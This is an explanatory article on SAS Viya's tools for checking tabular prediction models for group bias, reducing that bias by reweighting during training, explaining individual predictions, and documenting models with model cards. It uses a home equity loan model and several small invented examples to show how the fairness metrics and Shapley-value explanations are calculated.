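# Trustworthy AI features in SAS Viya: bias assessment, explainability and model cards

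## SAS Viya and how its trustworthy AI features came about

SAS Institute is a private software company based in Cary, North Carolina. It sells programs for statistics, data management and machine learning, and SAS Viya is its platform for preparing data and for building, deploying and monitoring predictive models. Viya includes three tools that the company markets as trustworthy AI. One compares how a model behaves for different groups of people, such as men and women. Another explains the model's predictions. The third, the model card, is a short structured summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits.

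SAS grew out of academic research in the 1960s and incorporated in 1976. *SAS marks 50 years with focus on trusted AI growth* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports more than 50,000 customers in over 150 countries. Forbes (2026) puts annual revenue at just over $3 billion and says the customers include 90 percent of the financial companies in the Fortune 100, all of its health and life-science firms, and almost every government department. These figures cover all SAS products, so they don't show how many customers run Viya or open its bias reports.

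### Why these customers must account for their models

Lenders have the oldest version of the problem. SAS (2023) says that the Diners Club card started in 1949 with a group of 200 white men, and that women and minorities in the United States could not get credit cards on their own until the mid-1970s. A formula that rewards a long credit history then gives lower scores to the people whom lenders had kept from building one. Lenders also face applicants who want to know why they were refused, and SAS (2018) notes that banking and finance regulations may require a certain level of interpretability.

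Insurers can face pressure from lawsuits. *Build without bias* (Mealin, 2025) cites a class action alleging that a large health insurer used a biased algorithm that wrongly denied major claims.

A health care model can cause harm that nobody intended. *Human Bias in Machine Learning* (Box, Snavely and Tesfaye, 2020) describes a model that Optum built to choose patients for care management programmes. Its training data included past spending on each patient, which was a poor measure of illness because less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The model therefore gave Black patients lower risk scores and a lower chance of a place. Few hospitals seem ready to catch such bias. SAS's *5 reasons AI models need more than good intentions* (2025) cites a figure that 16 percent of hospital executives have system-wide governance policies for data and AI.

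### One loan model, from data to monitoring

SAS teaches Viya with a table of home equity loans called HMEQ. *Deploying and Managing Models in SAS Viya* (Bakerman and Zitin, 2019) uses it in a course. The table has 5,960 rows, one per applicant, and about 20 percent of the applicants defaulted. The column BAD is 1 for an applicant who defaulted or fell behind and 0 for one who paid. Twelve other columns are inputs, including the amount requested, the ratio of debt to income and the number of delinquent credit lines. The table has no column for sex or age. To show where the bias tool applies, this example assumes that the lender has added a column for sex.

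Work begins in Model Studio, the point-and-click application in Viya where users train and compare models. On its Data tab, before any model exists, the user marks BAD as the target and can tick a box to have any column assessed for bias. Ticking it for sex makes sex a sensitive variable, a column whose groups the software will compare. According to SAS's *Develop Models Guide* (2026), the option works even for a column that the user has withheld from the model. This is useful because other columns can act as proxies for it. Box and colleagues look for proxies by making gender the target of a throwaway project and seeing which columns predict it, as marital status did in their hospital data.

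Next the user builds a pipeline, a structured flow of nodes that each perform one task (Tharrington, 2020, *How to explain your black box models in SAS Viya part 2*). By default, Model Studio trains on 60 percent of the rows, validates on 30 percent and keeps 10 percent for a final test. Eleven of the thirteen HMEQ columns have gaps, so Bakerman and Zitin add a node that fills each gap with the column's mean or most common value. They follow it with three competing models: a neural network, a random forest written in Python, and gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

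To use the explanation tool, the user opens a model node's "post-training" options, picks the plots and runs the pipeline. The model's results then include a page on interpretability and, for any column ticked earlier, one on fairness and bias.

A comparison node then selects a champion model. In the course, this was gradient boosting, which had the lowest misclassification rate and the highest KS statistic, a measure of how far the scores separate defaulters from the rest. The node does not use the bias report or the explanations to make this choice. SAS tells users that they may prefer another champion because of bias or explainability, but a person has to open the reports, decide that the findings matter and override the default manually.

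Registration copies the champion and the code that computes its scores into Model Manager, the Viya tool that stores and monitors models. The model card then appears there. An engineer can test the registered model on fresh data and publish it to wherever the lender scores applications, which might be Viya's own engine, a cloud service or a software container.

A lender may not base its decisions directly on a model's output. SAS's *Registering the whole pipeline, not just the model* (2026) describes a model that outputs P_BAD1, the predicted probability of default, and a credit team that ranks applications by expected loss, which is P_BAD1 multiplied by the requested loan amount. With invented amounts, a 40 percent risk on a $60,000 loan gives an expected loss of $24,000, while a 70 percent risk on a $10,000 loan gives $7,000. Since May 2026, users have been able to register the line of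 code that calculates expected loss together with the model. However, the bias page belongs to the modelling node, which comes before that line. A lender that checks P_BAD1 for bias but ranks applications by expected loss has therefore not checked the figure it uses to rank them.

SAS's *Deploy Insights Guide* (2026) shows how Model Manager monitors a model after deployment, using the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave a bank. Model Manager scores four quarterly tables of 1,000 customers each and charts how inputs and accuracy change. The user can set an alert, for instance when misclassification exceeds 0.2, and can rerun the whole pipeline on new data. Such thresholds need to be chosen carefully. In the loan data, about 20 percent of applicants default, so a useless model that predicted repayment for everyone would have a misclassification rate of about 0.2 and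 would barely trigger the alert.

### Event, cutoff and three rates

The bias reports and model cards use a few terms from classification. The event is the outcome whose probability the model predicts, here default. The cutoff is the probability above which the model classifies an applicant as someone who will default.

Take 1,000 invented applicants, of whom 200 go on to default and 800 repay. With a cutoff of 0.5 the model flags 180 people, 140 of them future defaulters and 40 of them people who would have repaid. Three rates describe the result:

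- The true positive rate is the share of actual defaulters whom the model flags, 140 out of 200.
- The false positive rate is the share of actual repayers whom it flags by mistake, 40 out of 800.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged applicants who really default, 140 out of 180.

Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 changes all three, although the model itself stays the same:

| Cutoff | Defaulters flagged | Repayers flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
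|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 140 | 40 | 70% | 5% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 170 | 130 | 85% | 16% | 57% |

The lender catches 30 more defaulters and turns away 90 more people who would have paid. Statistics can't determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile. A bias assessment involves calculating the same counts for each group of the sensitive variable and comparing the results.

A bias report is easy to misread if the reader doesn't first check which event the model predicts. In the loan model the event is undesirable, so a group with a higher average prediction is worse off. Tharrington and Kanjia (2022) demonstrate the report on Titanic passengers with survival as the event, so a higher prediction is favorable.

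### What arrived when

Of the three tools, only the model card dates from 2024, when SAS promoted it heavily.

- 2018 or earlier: Model Studio gained three kinds of explanation plot, known as partial dependence, ICE and LIME. SAS places them in version 8.2 of Visual Data Mining and Machine Learning, the product to which Model Studio then belonged. Version 8.3 was already current in November 2018.
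- By 2020: version 8.5 added a report based on Shapley values, which divide one prediction among its inputs, as SAS lists among that version's new features.
- October and November 2021: programmers got a command for measuring bias in October, and the Fairness and Bias tab followed in Model Studio a month later, according to SAS.
- October 2022: a command for reducing bias during training arrived, for programmers only.
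- July 2024: model cards appeared in Model Manager, as SAS's *Model cards, A/B test nodes, glossary REST-API & more* (2024) announced.
- March 2025: Model Manager began to track fairness measures over time. SAS (2025) gives the example of a credit model that passes its checks at launch and later approves fewer people from one group.
- June 2025: SAS's *Bias Detection and Reduction* (2025) presented a new ASSESSBIAS procedure and MITIGATEBIAS statement for people who write SAS code.
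- July 2026: a lighter card became available for every stored model, along with a field for approval status, as SAS's *A Model Card for Every Model* describes. SAS's *Export Your Model Card* covers the PDF export that came with the same release.

SAS's brochures from before the launch fit this order. *Trustworthy AI*, a brief from September 2023, already lists explanation plots, fairness assessment and bias mitigation. *Trustworthy AI Across the Data and AI Life Cycle*, a chart from March 2024, lists the same tools and marks model cards as "coming summer of 2024".

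Viya's bias tools came later than its explanation tools. When Box and colleagues wrote in 2020, a Viya user could produce explanation plots with a few clicks but had to look for bias by hand, by plotting predictions for each group and asking whether the differences had a good reason. The 2025 procedures run the same reweighting algorithm as the 2022 command, exponentiated gradient reduction, but they changed who could conveniently use it. It is less clear how many procedures include it. Mealin writes of "several" of the most popular ones in one paragraph and "every" machine learning procedure in another. "Several" is the safer reading, because the same article restricts the option to "supported" procedures.

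### The Data Ethics Practice

SAS's Data Ethics Practice handles the ethical side of this work. In 2022 SAS described it as a cross-functional team that helps employees and customers deploy systems that promote "human well-being, agency and equity". Reggie Townsend led it and also joined the committee that advised the US government on AI. Axios' *SAS' data ethics chief talks about keeping an ethical eye on AI* (2023) identified him as the Practice's director and reported his view that AI was advancing quickly without much regulation. He has since become Vice President of AI Ethics, Governance and Social Impact. According to SAS's *Reggie Townsend*, he oversees the Practice, now called the Data & AI Ethics Practice, as well as work on standards, accessibility and advice to customers.

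By SAS's own account, its internal governance covers sales and procurement as well as products. It includes advice to the leadership on opportunities that involve AI, and checks meant to find problems before an AI product is released. This governance applies to what SAS builds and sells, so a bank still has to decide whether its own loan model is fit to use. For that decision, SAS offers a questionnaire that the Practice helped turn into a public document.

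### The Life Cycle Workflow and its human approvals

The questionnaire, called the Trustworthy AI Life Cycle, follows the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is voluntary and groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. By January 2024, when SAS published *Embedding responsible AI best practices within the model lifecycle* (2024), Viya customers could use a ready-made workflow containing the steps. In April 2025 SAS (2025) released version 1.0 of a free edition on GitHub, which a team can copy and fill in using its own software, with a dated record of each change. Some steps differ between the two editions, and SAS based the public one on NIST's playbook as it stood in October 2023.

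The public edition has eight phases, from naming the people involved to a review of the whole project. In the second phase each role documents its own part. SAS's *Document project* attaches NIST's numbers to many of the items:

| Who answers | What they document | NIST items |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Purpose, limits, benefits and harms; end users; the current way of deciding; how users give feedback | Map 1.1, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 5.2 |
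| Model risk owner | Negative impacts and legal risks; how much risk the organisation accepts | Map 1.1, 3.2, 4.1; Measure 3.1 |
| Model engineer | How data reaches the model and where its output goes | Map 1.1, 1.2 |
| Data engineer | Variables for assessing bias; gaps in the data; private variables | Map 2.3; Measure 2.10 |
| Model developer or data engineer | Testing strategy; protected classes and their expected proportions | Map 5.1; Measure 1.1 |

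For the loan model, the data engineer would name sex as a variable for assessing bias, and the risk owner would write down what happens to a family that the lender wrongly refuses.

After each of these blocks, the model owner must say whether the documentation is complete, and if it isn't, the block is sent back. The model owner leads the project, approves the others' work and makes the final decision about the model's use. But SAS's *Identify stakeholders* allows one person to hold several roles, and model owners also sign off their own answers. In a small team, one person may therefore both provide the answers and approve them, without anyone else checking.

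The most important approvals come in the fourth phase, training and assessment. In SAS's *Train and assess model*, the developer first decides whether the model needs a bias evaluation. If so, the developer compares accuracy and average predictions between groups, and the model owner judges whether the differences are "satisfactory". SAS sets no threshold for this, so the lender has to set one. Explanations go through the same sequence. An owner who is not satisfied can order new data, further tuning, a different champion model, better documentation or an end to the project. The owner can also proceed with the model anyway and write down a justification.

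## Measuring and reducing bias between groups

The "Fairness and Bias" page of a model's results charts prediction bias and performance bias for each column that the user has marked "Assess this variable for bias". SAS's *The assessBias Action* defines prediction bias as a difference between groups in the model's average prediction, and performance bias as a difference between groups in how accurate the model is.

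SAS (2023) demonstrates these charts on a model of loan default, with the purpose of the loan as the sensitive variable. The first chart shows the average predicted probability of default for three groups: debt consolidation, home improvement, and applicants with no purpose on file. A single bar beside it shows the largest difference, 7.6 percentage points, between home improvement and applicants with no purpose on file. Another pair of charts compares accuracy in the same way, using the true positive rate, the KS statistic and log loss, a penalty that is larger when the model gave a low probability to the actual outcome. The largest KS gap, 11.3 points, also involves applicants with no purpose on file. Because both gaps involve missing data, the single bars don't show how the two stated purposes compare.

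### Five measures on nine applicants

The assessBias command and PROC ASSESSBIAS, its equivalent in the SAS language, give programmers a longer list of measures. SAS's *ASSESSBIAS Procedure* demonstrates them on nine invented credit applicants, with "good" credit as the event, so a high score is favorable. In group A, the three good applicants score 0.83, 0.76 and 0.36, and the two bad ones score 0.65 and 0.17. In group B, the three good applicants score 0.81, 0.63 and 0.55, and the one bad applicant scores 0.22.

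With a cutoff of 0.5, the model classifies everyone in group B correctly. In group A, it rejects one good applicant and accepts one bad one. In the table, Y is the real outcome, Ŷ is the model's classification, p̂ is the predicted probability, and 1 means "good". Each measure is the absolute difference between the two groups' figures.

| Measure | Figure for each group | Group A | Group B | Gap |
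|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ = 1) | 3/5 | 3/4 | 0.15 |
| Equal accuracy | P(Ŷ = Y) | 3/5 | 4/4 | 0.40 |
| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1), the true positive rate | 2/3 | 3/3 | 0.33 |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate or P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0), the false positive rate, whichever has the larger gap | 1/2 (false positive rate) | 0/1 (false positive rate) | 0.50 |
| Predictive parity (SAS) | Average p̂ | 0.5540 | 0.5525 | 0.0015 |

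The last row has a misleading name. In fairness research, such as the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova's, predictive parity means equal positive predictive value, so that a favorable decision is equally reliable in every group. The model accepts three applicants from each group. Two of the three are good in group A and all three are good in group B, a gap of 0.33. SAS reports this gap in another table, under the label "False Discovery Rate". A compliance officer who knows the research term could read 0.0015 in the last row and wrongly conclude that the model's approvals are equally reliable for both groups.

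The equalized odds figure depends on just the three bad applicants. If the model had accepted the only bad applicant in group B, the gap would still be 0.50, but in the opposite direction. SAS's table of bias metrics has no column for a margin of error, so users have to check the size of each group themselves.

The difference between approval rates can also understate a disadvantage when approvals are rare. *Bias Mitigating Machine Learning Training System* (Wu and Hunt, 2022), a SAS patent, connects demographic parity with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", which compares selection rates as a ratio. Here the ratio is 0.60 to 0.75, or exactly four fifths. Approval rates of 0.05 and 0.20 would also differ by 0.15, but one group would be only a quarter as likely as the other to be approved.

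With three or more groups, the software either reports the largest gap between any two of them or compares each group with a reference group. If approval rates are 40, 50 and 60 percent, the largest gap is 20 points, but no gap is larger than 10 points when the middle group is the reference, so the user's choice can halve the reported gap. The largest gap also tends to grow as the user adds groups, because small groups produce more extreme rates by chance.

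### Removing the sensitive column

An obvious remedy is to withhold the sensitive variable from the model. Tharrington and Kanjia tried this on their Titanic data. They trained a random forest to predict survival, then retrained it without sex or title (Mr, Mrs and so on), which is a close proxy for sex.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted survival | 0.775 | 0.514 | 0.135 | 0.256 |
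| True positive rate | 0.957 | 0.695 | 0.422 | 0.606 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.313 | 0.522 | 0.345 | 0.369 |

The gap in average prediction fell from 0.641 to 0.259, and equalized odds fell from 0.535 to 0.090. Some of this improvement came from making the model worse for women. The second forest identified more of the men who survived but missed many more of the women who did. The gap in log loss also grew from about 0.03 to 0.15, so the new model is less fair by that measure.

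The example code scores the same table the forest trained on. A forest with 1,000 trees of up to 21 levels can partly memorise its training cases, so these figures are probably better than they would be for new passengers. Some of the remaining gap may also come from memorised outcomes.

Excluding a group variable from a model's inputs can still leave a gap between groups, because other variables can act as proxies for it. In SAS's *Mitigating Bias of a Boosting Tree Model*, a model of the home equity loans doesn't use the applicant's job as an input, yet the share of applicants it classifies as likely defaulters is 11.7 percentage points higher for the self-employed than for office workers.

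### Retraining with new weights

SAS's own remedy is exponentiated gradient reduction (EGR), an algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018. EGR leaves the model's training method alone and changes how much each row of data counts. SAS's *Deep Dive on the mitigateBias Action* (2023) explains it with loan default and sex, which give four kinds of row: men who defaulted, men who repaid, women who defaulted and women who repaid. For demographic parity it works like this, with the defaults from SAS's *mitigateBias Action*:

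1. Train the model with a weight of 1 on every row and calculate the share of each group that it flags.
2. Subtract the overall share from each group's share. If every difference is within the tolerance (0.005), stop.
3. Keep two running totals θ for each group, one for exceeding the overall share and one for falling short of it. Multiply the difference by the learning rate (0.01), then add the result to the first total and subtract it from the second.
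4. Turn each total into a penalty, λᵢ = B × exp(θᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(θₖ)), where B is the bound (100).
5. Calculate new weights from the penalties, retrain the model and go back to step 2, for up to 10 iterations.

Suppose half the applicants are men, and the model flags 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women. The men's rate is 0.05 above the overall rate of 25 percent, so their totals become 0.0005 and −0.0005 and their penalties about 20.01 and 19.99. The algorithm divides the difference of 0.02 by the men's share of the data, 0.5, which gives 0.04. Men who defaulted now count as 0.96 of a row and men who repaid as 1.04, while women who defaulted count as 1.04 and women who repaid as 0.96. These weights push the retrained model slightly toward flagging fewer men and more women.

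A bound of 1,000 would change the weights by 0.4 instead of 0.04. When the change exceeds 1, the algorithm reverses the row's outcome during training, so a man who defaulted counts as one who repaid. Wu and Hunt found that too small a bound barely changes the gap, while too large a bound makes it swing back and forth between the groups. Their patent covers an automatic search for a bound in between, which SAS offers as the tuneBound option. The open-source package Fairlearn lacks this option.

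EGR works with many types of model, and it needs the sensitive variable only during training. A bank could therefore use data on sex to correct a model, then score new applicants without knowing their sex. Training takes longer because the model is retrained at every iteration.

SAS also mentions a theoretical guarantee that EGR can match the error rate of the best fair model. The guarantee applies to a randomised classifier, which chooses among several models by chance. SAS's gradient boosting procedure keeps only the iteration with the lowest bias, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to the model the customer gets.

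EGR tries to equalise different measures depending on how the programmer calls it. The mitigateBias command and the version for support vector machines in SAS's *mitigateBiasSVM Action* (November 2025) both default to SAS's predictive parity, the gap in average predictions. The neural network procedure in SAS's *MITIGATEBIAS Statement* (August 2026) defaults to demographic parity. Leaving this setting at its default would be unwise. If the nine credit scores above came from a first iteration under the predictive parity default, EGR would stop there, because both groups' averages are within 0.001 of the overall average, and the 0.33 gap in true positive rates would remain.

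### What retraining achieved

Demographic parity is the goal in three of SAS's worked examples, all of which use gradient boosting. *Mitigate Demographic Parity for a Nominal Target Variable* uses simulated data. The other two use the home equity loans. The sensitive variable is loan purpose in *Mitigating Bias of a Gradient Boosting Tree Model* and job in the example from two subsections back.

| Data and groups | Gap before | Gap after | Errors before | Errors after |
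|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, three groups | 37.0% | 1.1% | 50.1% | 52.7% |
| Loans, by purpose | 3.2% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Loans, by job | 11.7% | 6.5% | 11.2% | 11.6% |

In the simulated example, a 37-point gap nearly disappeared while the error rate rose by 2.6 points. This looks like the best trade-off overall, but the results for each group are much less encouraging. The true positive rate fell in all three groups, from 87 to 60 percent in one of them. In the group SAS labels "HighPriorGroup", the false positive rate rose from 4 to 27 percent, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.95 to 0.66. The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks events above non-events, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

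The published rates imply that about 7 percent of the cases in HighPriorGroup were real events, compared with a third in each of the other two groups. To flag all three groups equally often, the model had to flag far more people in HighPriorGroup than had the event, and it was poor at identifying those who did. Almost none of this is visible in the overall error rate. If the event were default, a lender using this model would refuse many more creditworthy people from the safest group.

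In the loan examples, EGR did not close the gaps. For loan purpose, the gap narrowed to 1.5 percent in the ninth iteration but widened again in the tenth. SAS says the model's accuracy did not change significantly, although errors rose by about a fifth. In all three examples, SAS measures the results on the model's training data, so they do not show whether the smaller gap would hold for new applicants.

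SAS acknowledges that tuning cannot always help. A group with one member has a true positive rate of either 0 or 1, and no weighting will bring that into line with the rate for a group of 1,000. The algorithm can also fail if everyone in a group has the same outcome. SAS warns that success after a single iteration may be a fluke, and that a sensitive variable with many levels can lead to poor solutions. Equalized odds is harder to reach than demographic parity because improving the true positive rate can worsen the false positive rate. In SAS's demonstration of equalized odds, EGR converged with a tolerance of 0.18, which lets a group's rate differ from the overall rate by up to 18 percentage points, a gap few lenders would want to call equal. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* adds that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy isn't always clear to practitioners.

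### Why no model passes every test

Better software would not remove the conflict between these measures. AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics*, which documents the eleven measures in Amazon's competing product, states that the ideas of fairness behind them cannot all hold at once. Chouldechova proved one version of this, and simple arithmetic shows why.

The earlier lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 default. The model flags 140 defaulters and 40 people who would have repaid. In a second group of 1,000 applicants, 400 default. To have the same true positive rate of 70 percent in this group, the model must flag 280 of the defaulters. To have the same positive predictive value of 78 percent, it must flag 360 people in total, including 80 of the 600 who would have repaid. The false positive rate is therefore 13 percent in the second group, compared with 5 percent in the first.

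In general, with p as the share of a group that has the event:

False positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − positive predictive value) / positive predictive value × p / (1 − p)

If the share of people who have the outcome differs between two groups, but the true positive rate and the positive predictive value are the same, the false positive rate must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly. Demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group, conflicts with accuracy even more directly. If 20 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second have the outcome, a perfect model would flag exactly those shares and so would not meet demographic parity.

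Tharrington and Kanjia say that reducing prediction bias often worsens performance bias and vice versa, and they advise data scientists to ask experts in the relevant field which one matters. This is good advice, but data scientists should ask before anyone sees the results. With five measures and a choice of reference group, a team that decides afterwards can usually find a number that makes its model look fair.

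### Who can use it, and with which models

Model Studio's point-and-click users can easily find bias between groups, but they still seem to need a programmer to reduce it. In April 2023 SAS had mitigation in Model Studio "on the Roadmap", but the tools it presented in June 2025 were again for programmers. Users can run mitigation code inside a Model Studio pipeline and read the results in the ordinary bias report, as SAS did with its loan example in 2023.

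Not every machine learning procedure in SAS Viya has bias mitigation, although Peyton Cuccia and Sean Mealin's *Build without bias* (August 2025), read literally, says that "every machine learning procedure" does. SAS's list of these procedures includes TSNE, which draws maps of data, and TABULARGAN, which generates synthetic tables. Neither predicts outcomes for people, so there are no predictions to correct. SAS seems to have added mitigation one model type at a time, since its *Optimize decision trees with this new feature* (2025) lists mitigation for random forests as new in April of that year. By July 2026, SAS's *Fair AI Tools Action Set* had dedicated commands for five types: decision trees, forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. Programmers can apply the general mitigateBias command to other types.

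For neural networks, the MITIGATEBIAS statement also requires the target to be a category, such as default or repayment. Programmers can't combine the statement with automatic tuning or cross-validation, a standard way to check a model on data it hasn't seen.

Evidence from outside SAS's documentation is limited. *SAS Trustworthy AI Examples* (Petterson, 2025), a regional user group paper by an author affiliated with SAS, describes 15 pipelines built on five public datasets. Five of the pipelines concern fairness. One uses an exponentiated gradient algorithm to reduce missed heart disease in women, and another sets separate cutoffs for age groups in credit scoring. Petterson reports that the credit scoring pipeline achieved equalized odds, but gives no bias figures from before or after mitigation for any pipeline. The paper also lists Fairlearn among its tools, so any improvements may not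 be due to Viya's own algorithm.

### Unflagged columns and overlapping groups

A report that shows no bias covers only the columns that someone flagged. If the lender flags sex but not age, Model Studio will not measure gaps by age, and it cannot assess a characteristic that the lender never recorded.

Flagging sex and age separately may not be enough either. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of young men and older women, but only 40 percent of older men and young women, and the four groups are equally large. The approval rate is then 60 percent for men, women, young applicants and older applicants. Both reports would show no gap, although young women are half as likely to be approved as young men. Cuccia and Mealin acknowledge that fixes for a single attribute often fail such overlapping groups. A user can combine sex and age into one column and flag that, but this creates the small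 groups and many levels that EGR handles poorly.

### Fairness after deployment

Model Manager's fairness monitoring can chart measures such as demographic parity and equal opportunity by age, gender or income bracket, and alert the team when those measures shift. SAS suggests responding by retraining the model or adjusting its thresholds. Setting separate thresholds for each group would require the lender to know and use the sensitive variable in every decision, a requirement that exponentiated gradient reduction (EGR) avoids.

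Demographic parity is easy to monitor because it depends only on the model's decisions. Equal opportunity also requires data on outcomes, and a borrower can take years to default. The lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so if the model starts to refuse creditworthy women, those mistakes will be missing from the monitoring data.

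## Explaining a model's predictions

Viya offers global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour over all cases, and local explanations, which account for a single prediction. A rejected loan applicant will ask about their own case, which calls for a local explanation rather than a bias report that compares groups of people.

### What Model Studio shows

Users can switch explanations on or change them without retraining the model. According to *How to Explain Your Black-Box Models in SAS® Viya®* (Güneş, Tharrington and colleagues, 2020), Model Studio ranks the inputs by importance and by default plots the effects of the top five. A text box beside each plot explains it for people who don't know that type of chart.

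Local explanations cover up to five cases at a time. According to *How to Interpret AI and Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Values* (2024), Model Studio picks five at random unless the user specifies which ones to use. Random selection is of little use to a lender, because at the home equity table's default rate of 20 percent, five random applicants include no defaulter about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Ullsokk, a SAS forum user, had the same problem with a customer churn model and asked how to inspect the 1 percent of customers at highest risk instead.

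The plots can also be unreadable if the pipeline transforms the data first. *Model Interpretability for Models with Uninterpretable Features* (2024) gives the example of a churn model whose inputs include principal components, each a weighted mix of the original columns. The plots then explain predictions in terms of "PC10" and "PC14". The workaround is to connect the model to an Ensemble node, which normally combines several models. With only one model attached, the predictions stay the same, but Model Studio explains them in terms of the original columns.

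### Effects over all cases

Variable importance ranks inputs by how much they matter to the model. For models made of decision trees, the ranking often reflects how many times the trees split the data on each input. For other models, an analyst can train one decision tree to imitate the predictions and use that tree's ranking, or shuffle one column at a time and measure how much accuracy drops. The ranking doesn't show the direction of an input's effect, such as whether a high debt ratio raises or lowers the predicted risk.

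Partial dependence plots add the direction. SAS's *PARTIALDEPEND Procedure* defines partial dependence as the model's average prediction for each value of an input. For the debt ratio, Viya works it out like this:

1. Take a sample of applicants.
2. Set everyone's debt ratio to the same value, say 20 percent, and leave their other inputs alone.
3. Score all the altered rows and average the predictions.
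4. Repeat for other debt ratios and plot the averages.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows how the prediction for one applicant changes as one input varies. Because it doesn't average over applicants, it can reveal effects that a partial dependence plot hides. Suppose a larger loan raises the predicted risk from 0.2 to 0.4 for half the applicants and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2 for the other half. The partial dependence plot shows 0.3 at both loan sizes, even though the loan amount changes every applicant's predicted risk.

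### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model around one case. Viya does this in three steps:

1. Generate synthetic rows around the applicant's values, varying each input independently according to its standard deviation in the training data.
2. Score these rows with the model.
3. Fit a weighted LASSO regression to the scores. LASSO is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero, which leaves a shorter list of inputs.

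Rows close to the applicant should count more than distant ones. The original LIME paper (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives each row the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the applicant and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Güneş and colleagues give the weight as exp(D/σ²), without the minus sign or the square on D. With σ = 1, a row at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02 under the original formula and 7.4 under theirs, so the most distant rows would count most. This is probably a misprint and not how the software works, since such a regression wouldn't be local.

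By default, LIME generates 500 rows per input, up to a million rows, according to SAS's *linearExplainer Action*. SAS's *LIME Procedure* gives the example of a credit applicant with six inputs, which means 3,000 rows. The model gives this applicant a 0.328 probability of bad credit, but the local regression gives 0.290, so the explanation doesn't quite match the model's prediction.

LIME's coefficients are also easy to misread. The coefficient for loan duration is 0.0067, so each extra month adds about 0.7 percentage points of risk for applicants similar to this one. That figure is not the 24-month term's contribution to the 0.328. When Ullsokk asked the forum for a LIME explanation of one customer's high score, the reply recommended Shapley values instead.

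### Shapley values by hand

A Shapley value is the share of one prediction credited to one input, averaged over all orders in which inputs can be added. For a model with M inputs, the value for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs. v(S) is the average prediction when the inputs in S have this applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the data.

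Take an invented loan model with three inputs: delinquencies (D), debt ratio (R) and loan amount (A).

| Inputs set to the applicant's values | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| D | 38% |
| R | 29% |
| A | 23% |
| D and R | 71% |
| D and A | 41% |
| R and A | 32% |
| All three | 74% |

This applicant's prediction is 74 percent, 54 points above the average. Delinquencies add 18 points when they come before the debt ratio and 42 when they come after it. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so the Shapley value of D is (3 × 18 + 3 × 42) / 6 = 30 points. The same calculation gives 21 points for R and 3 for A, and the three values add up to the 54-point difference.

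Every extra input doubles the number of subsets. Three inputs have 8 subsets and 23 inputs have 8,388,608, so Viya usually approximates.

### Kernel SHAP, HyperSHAP and TreeSHAP

Kernel SHAP was Model Studio's approximation in the older Viya 3.5. It draws synthetic rows from the distribution of each column and scores them. It then replaces every value with 1 if it is close to the applicant's and 0 if it isn't, and fits a weighted regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. If k is the number of inputs on which a row matches the applicant, its weight is:

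(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

With 23 inputs, a row that matches on 1 or 22 of them has a weight of 1/23, while a row that matches on 11 has a weight of about one eight-millionth. By default, values match if they are within a tenth of a standard deviation of each other, so random rows will rarely match on 22 inputs, even though the formula gives those rows the most weight.

In Viya 4, SAS replaced Kernel SHAP in Model Studio with its own method, HyperSHAP. The name stands for "hyperparameterized Shapley value estimation", according to SAS's *The shapleyExplainer Action*. (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, in *HyperSHAP*, use the same name for an unrelated method that explains model tuning.) For each subset of inputs, SAS's method copies the training table, sets those inputs to the applicant's values in every row, scores the copy and averages the predictions. Unlike Kernel SHAP,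 it does not fit a regression.

HyperSHAP saves time by skipping most subsets. At depth d, it scores only those with at most d inputs or at least M − d inputs. The table shows the time saved for 23 inputs and 6,275 training rows, the size of the home equity case below.

| Depth | Subsets | Rows to score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 301,200 |
| 2 | 554 | 3.5 million |
| No limit | 8,388,608 | 53 billion |

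Kernel SHAP would score 11,500 rows by default, which fits SAS's description of HyperSHAP as more accurate but greedier for computing power.

HyperSHAP loses information about interactions. Suppose three of an applicant's many inputs together raise the prediction 30 percentage points above the average, but add nothing singly or in pairs. Each should get 10 points. Depth 1 covers the case where an input is added first and contributes nothing, and the case where it is added last and contributes 30 points. If the software simply averaged the two, each input would get 15 points, for a total of 45 instead of 30.

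HyperSHAP adjusts the intercept, the starting value to which it adds the inputs' contributions, so that the total still equals the prediction. In this example the intercept would have to fall from 10 percent to −5 percent. Something similar seems to have happened to forum user GuyTreepwood, who ran HyperSHAP at depth 1 on a random forest with 17 inputs and got an intercept of −0.081. The inputs' contributions added up to 0.214, and the negative intercept brought the total down to the prediction of 0.133. Xin Hunt, a SAS employee and co-author of the 2020 paper, replied that the intercept is the model's "default prediction" when it has no information about a case. Hunt wrote that it should be close to the average prediction, but that estimation errors can move it.

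An intercept far from the average prediction is a sign of a poor approximation, but Model Studio users have to calculate the intercept themselves by subtracting all the Shapley values from the prediction. As of February 2024, they couldn't improve the approximation by increasing the depth. Programmers can, but SAS's *shapleyExplainer Action* only allows a depth of 1 (the default) or 2.

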